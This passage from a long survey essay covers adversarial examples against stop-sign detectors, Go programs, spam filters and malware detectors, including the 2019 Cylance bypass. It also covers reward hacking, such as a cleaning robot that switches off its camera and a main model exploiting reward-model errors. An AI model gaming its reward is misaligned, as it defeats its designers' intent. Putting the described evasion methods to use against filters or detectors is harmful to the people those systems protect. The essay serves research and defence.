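The categories differ in how much they constrain the attacker. Someone pirating a boxing match has to show that match, while a spammer can write any advert from scratch. They also differ in how other people react. The pirate's viewers want the attack to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping, but someone who hears a voice assistant receive a strange command may intervene. Gilmer and colleagues admitted that the voice example works only if the device does not confirm the command aloud.

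In "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018), Justin Gilmer and his colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make a change to the input that people couldn't notice, and found no compelling case. They accepted that a less noticeable change often helps, because the attacker can deny responsibility more easily or continue for longer. But invisibility isn't required, because an attacker who cannot make an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different input. One convincing example would overturn this conclusion, and they allowed that one might emerge.

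Gilmer and colleagues tested how well a defence against small changes works against a less restricted attacker. They used the best available defence for handwritten digits, which could withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. It failed completely when they altered only the background, leaving the digit readable. They also drew a straight line across each image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model and produced an error within six attempts half the time.

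### The case for knocking the sign over

Gilmer and colleagues then applied this reasoning to the stop sign. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a particular junction can do almost anything to the sign or its surroundings, including putting a bag over the sign, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against any model, whereas an adversarial pattern takes expertise and may not transfer to the model in the car.

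*Talk Proposal* (2019), a first-hand account of *ShapeShifter*, confirms that the subtler method takes work. It describes repeated rounds of designing, making and testing the signs.

The other half of the argument is that sign detection also fails without an attacker. Signs blow over, some junctions lack signs they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs on them. Detectors also misread normal signs. Quartz mentions a Carnegie Mellon professor whose Tesla took a highway junction sign for a speed limit of 105 miles an hour. Designers therefore have to make cars that remain safe when sign detection fails, and an altered sign should then do little harm. Cars that depend on reading every sign correctly endanger the public even if nobody tampers with the signs.

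Gilmer and colleagues also questioned whether a carmaker should want a model that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less accurately. They found similar problems with other popular examples, such as a driver altering a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. A person may review the photograph, and mud or a retractable cover would hide the plate from both the camera and the reviewer.

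### Would the attacker mind being noticed?

The argument assumes that the attacker does not care whether anyone notices. This is plausible if the attacker wants a single crash, but not if they want crashes to continue for weeks. Drivers may report a fallen sign quickly, while graffiti can stay in place. If a road crew replaced a fallen sign after one day but left stickers up for 30, the stickers would cause as many missed stops even if each passing car were only one-thirtieth as likely to miss the stop. Road authorities' repair records could supply real figures, but Gilmer and colleagues gave none.

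A subtle change can also affect machines while sparing human drivers. This gives an attacker who wants to discredit one robotaxi company, or harm its passengers, a reason to leave the sign readable to people, although one who wants as many crashes as possible would do better to knock the sign down, because that endangers everyone. Stickers that pass for vandalism would also make intent harder to prove. The strength of these replies depends on what real attackers want, and past attacks can help show that.

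These replies justify studying stickers, but not invisible changes. An attacker who wants an altered sign to stay in place needs it to look ordinary, and graffiti may be ordinary enough. In the taxonomy, such an attack is non-suspicious rather than indistinguishable. Some later researchers tried to make attacks non-suspicious. *NaturalAE* (2020) criticised earlier attacks on detectors as easy for people to notice, and tried to make the changes resemble real-world noise.

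### Is a false sign like a missing one?

The argument also holds only if a car that can handle a missing sign can handle a false one. When a sign is missing, a car programmed to be cautious can use its map or slow down at any junction it cannot interpret. A false sign gives the car a wrong instruction. A car that reads "speed limit 45" on a stop sign may keep going, and one that detects a stop sign on a fast road may brake in front of other traffic, which slowing down at unmarked junctions would not prevent.

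Attackers can create a false traffic sign without altering a real one. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Rogue Signs*, altered adverts and other harmless signs so that a classifier identified them as traffic signs. *Seeing isn't Believing* reports that, in road tests at 30 kilometres an hour, posters made a detector report a nonexistent stop sign in 76% to 78% of frames. The researchers noted that a car might brake immediately if it detected a stop sign 10 metres ahead.

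Gilmer and colleagues partly answered this by noting that a car must also cope with false signs, such as a road sign on a T-shirt or a convincing fake put up by an attacker. But people can see a fake sign and report it, while nobody would think to report an advert that only a machine reads as a stop sign, so this answer again assumes that the attacker does not mind being noticed.

### How often does a car have to cope?

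In the paper, Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on a related point. He argued that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find and repeat them. Suppose a car misses one stop sign in 10,000 by chance and handles 99% of those misses safely. It would fail dangerously at one sign in a million. If an attacker's pattern hid one sign every time, the same car would fail dangerously once in every 100 visits to that junction, and the attacker could choose one where missing a stop was especially dangerous. Knocking the sign over would have the same effect. His argument therefore weakens the claim that ordinary failures already prepare a car for attacks, but not the claim that crude attacks are easier.

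Goodfellow proposed choosing models according to how often they would face an attacker. In one comparison of image classifiers, a model trained to resist small changes was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure does not apply directly to road signs, but few people would expect attackers to have altered one sign in 14.

Tests of complete cars are also needed to show whether and how they cope when a stop sign is missing, altered or false. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that designers would have to build control systems that handle detection errors safely, but they tested no vehicles, and stating this requirement doesn't show that any car meets it.

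## The view that adversarial examples are a concrete AI safety problem

Many AI safety researchers study adversarial examples because they show that a model can work well in ordinary use and still fail badly on inputs its designers never considered. These researchers don't expect anyone to put stickers on a stop sign, but they worry that more powerful AI systems will have the same weakness. This view took shape between 2016 and 2021, as researchers brought a finding from computer security into a field mainly concerned with accidents.

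### Accidents, security and abuse

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted to replace speculation about superintelligent machines with problems that researchers could test on existing systems. They defined an accident as a situation in which a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results".

They described five problems that could cause accidents, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

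- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** people cannot check every decision, so the robot has to learn from limited feedback which stray objects are rubbish.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out new methods, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
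- **Distributional shift:** the robot uses methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

In the first two cases, the designer has given the robot the wrong objective. In the last two, the objective is right but the robot acts on poor information. Oversight is a problem when designers know what they want but checking for it often is impractical.

Amodei and colleagues left attacks off this list and mentioned them near the end of the paper under "security", one of several related subjects along with privacy and fairness. They distinguished security from abuse in a footnote. The first example in each row of the table comes from their paper, and the last column applies the categories to roads and computer networks.

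| Category | What happens | Example from the paper | Example from roads or networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A system causes harm that its designer did not intend | A cleaning robot washes an office pet with soap | A car misses a stop sign covered in snow |
| Security | An attacker exploits someone else's legitimate system | A criminal fools a face recognition system | Someone puts stickers on a stop sign |
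| Abuse | An attacker uses an AI system to do harm | A criminal trains a system to break into websites | Someone uses an AI model to write malware |

By these definitions, an altered stop sign is a security problem. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that the categories can overlap. Someone who fools an AI model's filter to get help with a crime has breached the model's security in order to abuse it.

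### Safety checks that fail silently

Distributional shift, in which the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, is the accident problem most like an adversarial attack. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model to perform well most of the time despite this shift, and to give some warning when it was performing badly.

Existing models often gave no warning when they were wrong. Speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings, for example, made many mistakes on noisy ones, yet often assigned high confidence to the wrong words. If a medical classifier did the same, a hospital that sent only uncertain cases to a doctor would miss the errors the classifier made with high confidence. The paper warned that safety checks based on trained models "may fail silently and unpredictably" when the models encounter data that differ enough from their training data. Its example was a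 check that uses a vision model to determine whether a route is clear. If a car's planner relies on the same model, an error in the model will make the planner and the check fail together.

Engineers can correct for some shifts. One method assumes that the right label for any given input stays the same and that only the frequency of different inputs changes. It then gives each training example x the following weight:

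weight = p*(x) ÷ p₀(x)

Suppose night-time pictures make up 2% of a car's training data but half of the pictures its camera takes in use. Each night-time picture gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25, and each daytime picture gets about 0.5. The model then learns as if half its training pictures had been taken at night. Amodei and colleagues cautioned that the weights become unreliable unless the distributions of pictures in training and in use are close, and that engineers cannot test the assumption about labels.

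This method would not help much against stickers. A stop sign with stickers is still a stop sign, so the assumption about labels holds. But if the training data contain no such signs, p₀(x) is zero and there are no examples to weight. The attacker also chooses p* and, unlike snow that happens to hide a sign, will pick inputs on which the model fails.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses adversarial examples as a possible source of reward hacking, where no attacker is needed. A designer might train a neural network to judge something abstract, such as whether an office is tidy, and reward a robot according to the network's score. The network could have adversarial examples, and a robot trained to maximise the score might find one. Amodei and colleagues suggested borrowing defences from research on adversarial examples, but noted that these would address only some kinds of reward hacking.

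### How the stop sign became an AI safety example

In February 2017, OpenAI's post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety". The wording echoed the title of the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, although that paper had classified such attacks under security. The post, whose six authors included Goodfellow and Papernot, illustrated the danger with Papernot's hypothetical stop sign.

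The post gave two main reasons for treating adversarial examples as an AI safety problem. First, researchers could work on them immediately, whereas many of the field's hardest questions concerned machines far more intelligent than people, which did not yet exist. Second, adversarial examples showed that even simple systems could behave in ways nobody intended. In one of the post's examples, changes too small for a person to see could make a program that had learned to play Pong by trial and error move its paddle down when it should have moved up.

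OpenAI also considered the problem hard enough to need serious research. Only two defences had helped much. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data, and defensive distillation trains a second model on the probabilities that a first model produces. An attacker with more computing power could break both. They worked partly by accident, because they flattened the model's output around each training example and left the attacker without a useful gradient. The errors remained, and an attacker could find them by training a substitute model and using its adversarial examples against the original.

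According to an article republished by the Future of Life Institute in May 2017, attacks were still ahead but defence was "starting to catch up". Later experience was less encouraging. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a defence, from a leading security conference, that classified about 92% of ordinary images correctly. When he changed one character in the attack code, reversing the direction of the search, accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

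The view that adversarial examples are a safety problem also reached policymakers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covered them in a series of briefs on key concepts in AI safety. It treated robustness, meaning resistance to unusual inputs, as one of the field's three main branches, alongside assurance and specification.

### Stop signs without attackers

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a research agenda with four parts: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman worked on both this paper and the 2016 one. This time the agenda included adversarial attacks, which made up half of the part on robustness. The other half covered rare and extreme events.

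The stop sign example appeared under rare events. A sign may be tilted, partly hidden or displayed on a panel of lights. A car should ignore some stop signs, such as one fixed to an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is rare and involves no attacker, but there are many of them, and an error "can directly cause a crash and loss of life".

Hendrycks and colleagues gave models that detect intruders and malware as examples of systems that might be attacked, because intruders and people who write malware have an obvious reason to avoid detection. They urged researchers to look beyond small changes to images and study visible attacks, attacks the defender has not anticipated, and black-box attacks. They also suggested that a car could detect an altered image by checking for inconsistencies between its cameras.

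This division is consistent with the objection that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. The road sign remains a safety example even if no attacker would bother with stickers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that research on attacks and research on rare events might eventually merge, because a model trained to handle the worst inputs an attacker can find may also handle unusual inputs that arise by chance.

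### What a small failure can prove

In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (catherio, 2019), Catherine Olsson called most explanations of why adversarial examples are worrying "overly literal". Olsson still thought they deserved serious concern as a proof of concept. If a system is safe only when its classifier never makes an obvious mistake, adversarial examples prove that the system is unsafe. In a companion post, Olsson added that machine-learning experts usually understand the difference between an unsolved research problem and a real-world threat, but journalists and policymakers often miss it.

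The proof of concept covers existing classifiers, but a more capable system might not have the weakness, since many of a weak model's errors disappear as it improves. To test this, researchers needed a system that was already far better than people at its task.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players of Go take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The researchers expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit because it played far better than any person, had trained against an opponent that was always trying to win, and searched through possible continuations before each move, which could correct mistakes in its initial evaluation.

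The attacking program could only make legal moves. It won by steering the game into positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly, and these positions served as the adversarial examples.

Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's neural network to predict replies but had no access to the network's weights. An untrained adversary would have lost every game, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

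The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass while behind on points and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

They repeated the attack against the corrected program and found a different strategy. The new adversary encouraged KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Amodei and colleagues had warned about this kind of silent failure, though the programs they discussed were much less skilled.

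The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. When KataGo examined ten million positions, which could take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, but it beat KataGo by exploiting a blind spot. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from records of the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a highly ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people used the strategy against several other leading Go programs, although without retraining, the adversary itself won only 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against another.

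### What later defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in the middle of a ring attack. By May 2023, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was to give KataGo more of this special training. The second was to run nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The third was to build a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design had caused the weakness.

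| Defence | New adversary's strategy | Positions examined per move by the defended program | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Capturing a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Capturing a ring, after taking part in the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
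| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Capturing a ring, after separate training | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Capturing a ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences reliably stopped attacks that the program had been trained against, and some new attacks became much less effective when the program searched further. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. However, training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it was attacking. Small changes to the size of the ring or the stones inside it could make an attack work again, although people found every version about equally easy to stop.

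Tseng and colleagues thought that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks. But finding those attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. More efficient methods of finding weaknesses could narrow that gap. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which doesn't need to train an adversary to find situations in which a program fails.

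The Go results are strong evidence against the idea that high average performance brings reliability in the worst case, but they are weaker evidence about other systems. Wang and colleagues accepted that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, and Tseng and colleagues suspected that the cause was training by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter a strategy that a strong player would not try. This explanation does not apply to sign classifiers, which learn from labelled photographs and still have adversarial examples.

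### When the attacker is the training process

Blind spots are harmless in an AI system that plays board games, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the research group FAR.AI, explains how similar ones could make other AI systems dangerous. Developers often use one model to help train another. In one common method, they train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

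Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 10 and correctly scores 9,999 of 10,000 possible answers. The best of these gets 9, but the remaining answer is useless and gets 10. A test on random answers would show an error rate of 0.01%, but training the main model to get the highest score would select the useless answer every time. This can happen without the main model intending to deceive, because a search for high scores also finds scoring errors.

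This is the kind of reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues had linked to adversarial examples. The FAR.AI essay rates the risk as high where the main model learns directly from a second model's scores. It rates the risk lower where the main model learns by imitating people, or where developers use the second model only to test the finished system, because training is then less likely to exploit the second model's weak points.

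People can correct a reward model during training by continuing to rate the main model's answers. The reward model then has to be accurate only for the kinds of answers the main model currently gives, and each correction removes an error that training has found. According to the essay, this helps, but the main model may find new errors faster than people can correct them. Experiments are needed to determine which process is faster. The Go results suggest only that correcting one error may leave close variants of it in place.

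In 2023, the essay estimated a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. The estimates were subjective, and "solved" meant only that attackers could not cause a catastrophe. The essay therefore favoured designing training methods that tolerate vulnerable models.

### Does reading signs correctly say anything about goals?

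A system can perceive the world accurately and still pursue the wrong objective, as a cleaning robot may when it knocks over a vase it can see. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign has a sound objective but wrong information. Amodei and colleagues distinguished these two kinds of failure, and Hendrycks and colleagues treated robustness and alignment as separate parts of their agenda. Building a sign classifier that resisted every sticker would not show that anyone knew how to give an AI system the right goals.

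Reward models link adversarial examples to AI safety, because an error in a reward model can teach the main model the wrong goal. But this link does little to justify the most common kind of research, which studies changes to images too small to notice. Training can push a main model towards any answer that scores well, however strange. The defence that Gilmer and colleagues tested withstood small changes to handwritten digits but failed when they drew a line across the picture. Withstanding small changes is therefore weak evidence that a reward model would survive an unrestricted search for high-scoring answers. The FAR.AI essay also concedes that the main model's own vulnerability to attack need not be dangerous if its goals are good.

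A 2019 debate in the online journal Distill suggested a different connection, between adversarial examples and the problem of specifying goals. *Discussion and Author Responses* contrasts two explanations of adversarial examples. They may be bugs, caused for instance by too little training data, that better training might remove. Or they may arise because models rely on patterns that help predict the label but that people do not notice. On the second explanation, a model can do exactly what its training rewarded without learning what its designers intended. This resembles the problem of specifying goals, but the resemblance doesn't show that solving one problem would solve the other.

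### What caused two fatal crashes

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) criticised the 2016 list for locating safety problems inside the technical system. They compared three of its five problems with real cases and found that official investigators had often blamed people and organisations.

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian as she crossed away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida after its system failed to distinguish the lorry's white side from the sky. The driver could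 have taken control but did not, and the NTSB named overreliance on automation among the main causes.

Raji and Dobbe argued that both companies were testing unfinished products on public roads and should have expected the software to fail. They wanted researchers to start with real accidents and to consider engineering practice and the people a system affects, as well as its design.

Raji and Dobbe's criticism weakens the case for treating adversarial examples as a leading safety problem, since nobody had attacked either car and investigators did not mainly blame the models. But they did not examine distributional shift, the accident problem closest to adversarial examples, and both crashes began with a perception error. A better model or an attentive driver might have prevented the crashes, and an attentive driver could also have stopped for a sign covered in stickers.

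## The view that security classifiers face the real attackers

Spam filters and malware detectors are under constant attack, because they exist to stop people who want to get past them. By contrast, nobody attacked the cars in the Uber and Tesla crashes, and most road signs stand for years without anyone tampering with them. Some security researchers therefore hold that adversarial misclassification is oldest and most serious in security classifiers, and that research has focused too much on images.

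In their history of the field, *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace its start to work on spam in 2004. They call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues' results on images drew wide attention. Even before 2004, researchers had fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like materials. Biggio and Roli complain that later work on deep networks rediscovered much that security researchers already knew.

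### Spam filters and innocent words

The spam filters of the early 2000s learned from the words in a message. A common type, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight:

weight = log(share of spam containing the word ÷ share of legitimate email containing it)

If a word appears in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate email, its weight is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1. If the shares are reversed, the weight is about −2.1. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold, so it is a linear classifier like the malware detector in the earlier example.

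The programmer Paul Graham, who did much to popularise these filters, thought spammers could evade them only by adding more innocent words or using fewer incriminating ones. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that spammers were trying both and that his own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. He had argued the year before that the most useful innocent words, such as the names of a person's friends, differ for each recipient and that spammers could not discover them.

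John Graham-Cumming, who worked on a free email filter called POPFile, tested whether adding words to spam could get it past a filter, and presented the results at a conference in January 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes the experiment. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then sent 10,000 messages to a single user and recorded which ones arrived. By training a second filter on the results, he found a small set of words that could get spam past the first. He considered the method impractical, and email programs could defeat it by blocking the remote images he used to detect which messages had arrived.

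A spammer might not need the 10,000 messages. In *spam classification breaker*, a post to a programmers' mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that he had also collected uncommon words from public web pages that mentioned his email address. His filter associated about 40% of them purely with legitimate email. This method worked less well than sending test messages, but it showed that Graham had been too confident about what spammers could find out.

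Filter companies disagreed about how much added words affected Bayesian filters. Graham-Cumming noticed that two companies selling other kinds of filter said the words could defeat Bayesian ones, while a company selling a Bayesian filter said the words had little effect.

### The spammer's problem as a calculation

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this contest into a mathematical game between a filter and a spammer who pays for every change to a message. In simplified form, the spammer starts with a message x and looks for an altered message x′ that does the following:

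minimise W(x, x′), subject to C(x′) = "harmless" and x′ still doing its job

W is the total cost of the changes and C is the filter's verdict. Dalvi and colleagues handled the last condition by assigning a high cost to changing anything the sales pitch needs. The spammer makes the changes only if their total cost is less than the gain from delivering the message.

This formulation, unlike the usual one for images, sets no fixed bound ε on the size of the change. An attacker can accept a large change if it takes little effort, but may have to reject a small one if it removes the product's name.

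Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 3.0. A spammer has written a message containing "pills" (weight 2.4), "discount" (1.6), "order" (0.7) and "now" (0.3), for a total of 5.0. The spammer must lower the score by at least 2.0, and a delivered message is worth 10 units. These are the available changes, with invented numbers:

| Change | Effect on the score | Cost to the spammer |
|---|---|---|
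| Add "minutes" | −0.9 | 1 |
| Add "thesis" | −0.7 | 1 |
| Add "attached" | −0.5 | 1 |
| Replace "discount" with "cheaper" | −0.7 | 2 |
| Remove "pills" | −2.4 | 12 |

The lowest-cost option is to add the three innocent words, which costs 3 units and lowers the score to 2.9, so the filter delivers the message. Removing "pills" would also get the message through, but recipients wouldn't know what was for sale, and the cost of 12 exceeds the gain of 10. The filter's owner could respond by lowering the threshold to 2.0. The three words would then no longer be enough, but the filter would also block a shop's genuine email containing "discount" and "order", which scores 2.3.

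Dalvi and colleagues tested their version of the game on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam message delivered and had one unit deducted for each word added, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. They also tried deducting by the character and limiting the spammer to swapping words for synonyms. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed.

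| What the spammer could do | Missed by an ordinary filter | Missed by a filter that expected the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | no test |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty well-chosen words was enough to make the ordinary filter useless. The improved filter did better because it estimated, for each message, the probability that a spammer had started with something more obvious and disguised it with the least effort. It also blocked no legitimate messages in the word-adding test, whereas the ordinary filter blocked two. A message that looked like undisguised spam was probably legitimate, because a competent spammer would have disguised it.

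These results depend on the generous assumptions that the spammer knew every weight in the filter and that the filter's designers knew the spammer's costs and strategy. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take repeated turns in the word-adding game, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Once spammers had used a set of innocent words, the filter stopped counting those words as evidence of legitimate mail. The spammers then dropped them, the filter began counting them again, and its performance swung back and forth between two levels.

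### Attacking a filter from outside

Spammers do not usually know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that they do, and asked how much a spammer could learn by sending test messages to an account behind the filter. They proved that, for a linear filter that checks only whether each word is present, a spammer can find a way to get a message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages required grows at most polynomially with the number of words, so the search remains feasible even for large vocabularies.

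Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. More than half of the disguises it found needed at most 17% more changes to the message than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. But the method took many test messages, typically about 261,000 against the naive Bayes filter when the attacker tried words from a 23,000-word dictionary. Restricting the search to 1,000 common words reduced this to about 25,000, which an email provider might still notice. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the method failed at the first step because the classification depended largely on features other than the words in the body. Lowd and Meek pointed out that they had designed the method to be easy to analyse and that a spammer with some knowledge of email could manage with far fewer messages.

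In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek also measured simpler attacks on the same kind of data. They counted how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter. Random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer, because so much spam already contained them. Common English words worked, but between 845 and 2,110 were needed. Words that were frequent in ordinary writing but rare in spam worked much better, and fewer than 150 were enough with the best list for each filter. A spammer who could send test messages needed only 30.

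The filters in these experiments were set to block 10% of legitimate email, far more than most users would tolerate, although part of that figure came from people mislabelling messages. The filters became easier to fool when Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5%, so the 10% setting did not exaggerate their weakness.

Of their two filters, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter under ordinary conditions. It learns to separate spam from legitimate mail instead of modelling each class. But it relied more heavily on a few words. Adding the word it rated most innocent achieved 63% of the score reduction that a typical blocked spam needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Anyone choosing on accuracy alone would have picked the filter that was more vulnerable to an attacker who could find its strongest words. For this reason, Biggio and Roli recommend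 comparing classifiers under simulated attacks of increasing strength.

The most promising defence was frequent retraining, which worked well in Lowd and Meek's preliminary results, especially when the newest messages counted for more. But retraining also gives attackers a chance to corrupt what the filter learns. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment in which researchers put common English words into the spam that a filter learned from, and the filter began to treat those words as signs of spam wherever they appeared. In one test, the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 94% to 84%, and in another from 84% to 67%. Attackers who can influence a filter's training can therefore damage it by causing false alarms as well as misses.

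According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting their text inside pictures in 2005 to avoid word-based filters. Filter designers responded by recognising known pictures and extracting the text from suspicious ones. Spammers then added random visual noise, similar to the distortion in CAPTCHAs, and designers trained new classifiers on how the images looked. The volume of image spam eventually fell, while spammers moved on to other tricks. Spammers made these pictures from scratch rather than slightly altering innocent ones, which is why Gilmer and colleagues used one to illustrate an attack that standard research on small changes does not cover.

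### Programs that still have to run

A spam message can carry a few stray words and still sell pills, but a program may crash if one instruction is wrong. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why this makes attacks on malware detectors different from attacks on images. They distinguish the real object z, such as an app, from the list of numbers x that the classifier receives. A function φ connects them:

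φ(z) = x

An attacker altering an image can follow the gradient back through φ to work out directly which pixels to change. This is usually impossible with software. The attacker can calculate a list of numbers that the detector would label harmless, but can't tell from the list which program would produce it, and there may be no working program that would.

Suppose a detector scores apps by whether they send text messages, show a map, ask for the user's location and contact a server. A malicious app makes money by sending texts to expensive numbers. Removing that feature would lower its score most, but it would also end the fraud. The attacker instead adds a map, which lowers the score by 0.5. The map needs the user's location and a server, which each raise the score by 0.2, so the net reduction is only 0.1. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unwanted extras side-effect features, and an attacker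 has to count them before deciding whether a change is worthwhile.

They set out four constraints that any attack on real objects must meet:

- **Available transformations:** the attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics:** the altered program must still do what the attacker wants. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker has to rely on tests.
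- **Plausibility:** the result should look ordinary to an analyst who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the changes must survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

All four constraints have counterparts for images, but almost any set of pixel values makes a valid picture, so the attacker is mainly concerned with how the picture looks. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that limiting the size of the change is less relevant for software than for images.

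Several earlier attacks on malware detectors failed one of these tests. One attack added entries to the list of permissions and components that every Android app must declare. The app still worked, but a defender could remove permissions it never used. Another attack left traces that simple checks would find, and a third may have changed what many of the programs did. An attack's success against a list of features can therefore overstate the threat from real malware.

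Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack intended to meet all four constraints, using automated tools that transplant working code from one program into another. They tested it on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. Their targets were DREBIN, a well-known research detector, and a hardened version that spreads its decision over more features so an attacker has to change more of them. The attack evaded both detectors and produced thousands of altered apps, in a few minutes each on average. The researchers concluded that criminals could realistically sell such alterations as a service. They shared their code only with other researchers, through a private repository.

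Both targets were single classifiers from academic research, not commercial products with several layers of defence. Biggio and Roli argue that even in a so-called black-box attack, the attacker has to know or discover what kind of features the detector uses. They point out that adding code that never runs achieves nothing against a detector that judges programs by what they do when running.

Few researchers had examined these questions. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning published over six years, of which only about 40 focused on malware. Many of the malware papers altered lists of features without producing a program.

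### The 2019 attack on Cylance

In July 2019, a small Australian security company, Skylight Cyber, showed that a commercial product, CylancePROTECT, had the same weakness. It used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious, and its maker promoted it as an AI-based alternative to traditional antivirus software. Skylight's Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini studied how the product worked and reported "a peculiar bias towards a specific game", in a passage preserved by the AI Incident Database. CylancePROTECT gave much safer scores to files containing certain text associated with that computer game. The researchers added such text to malicious files without changing the malicious code.

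They reported that this got all ten leading malicious programs of May 2019 past the detector, along with nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy said the analysis, the attack and the blog post took about a week in total. The two did not warn the maker before publishing, because they did not regard the problem as an ordinary software vulnerability.

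Three days later, the product's maker disputed how serious the problem was. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) said that the method was "not a universal bypass" and that it defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company had already corrected the scoring on its own servers, and it promised an update for customers' computers within days. To make the correction, Cylance added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features were having too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

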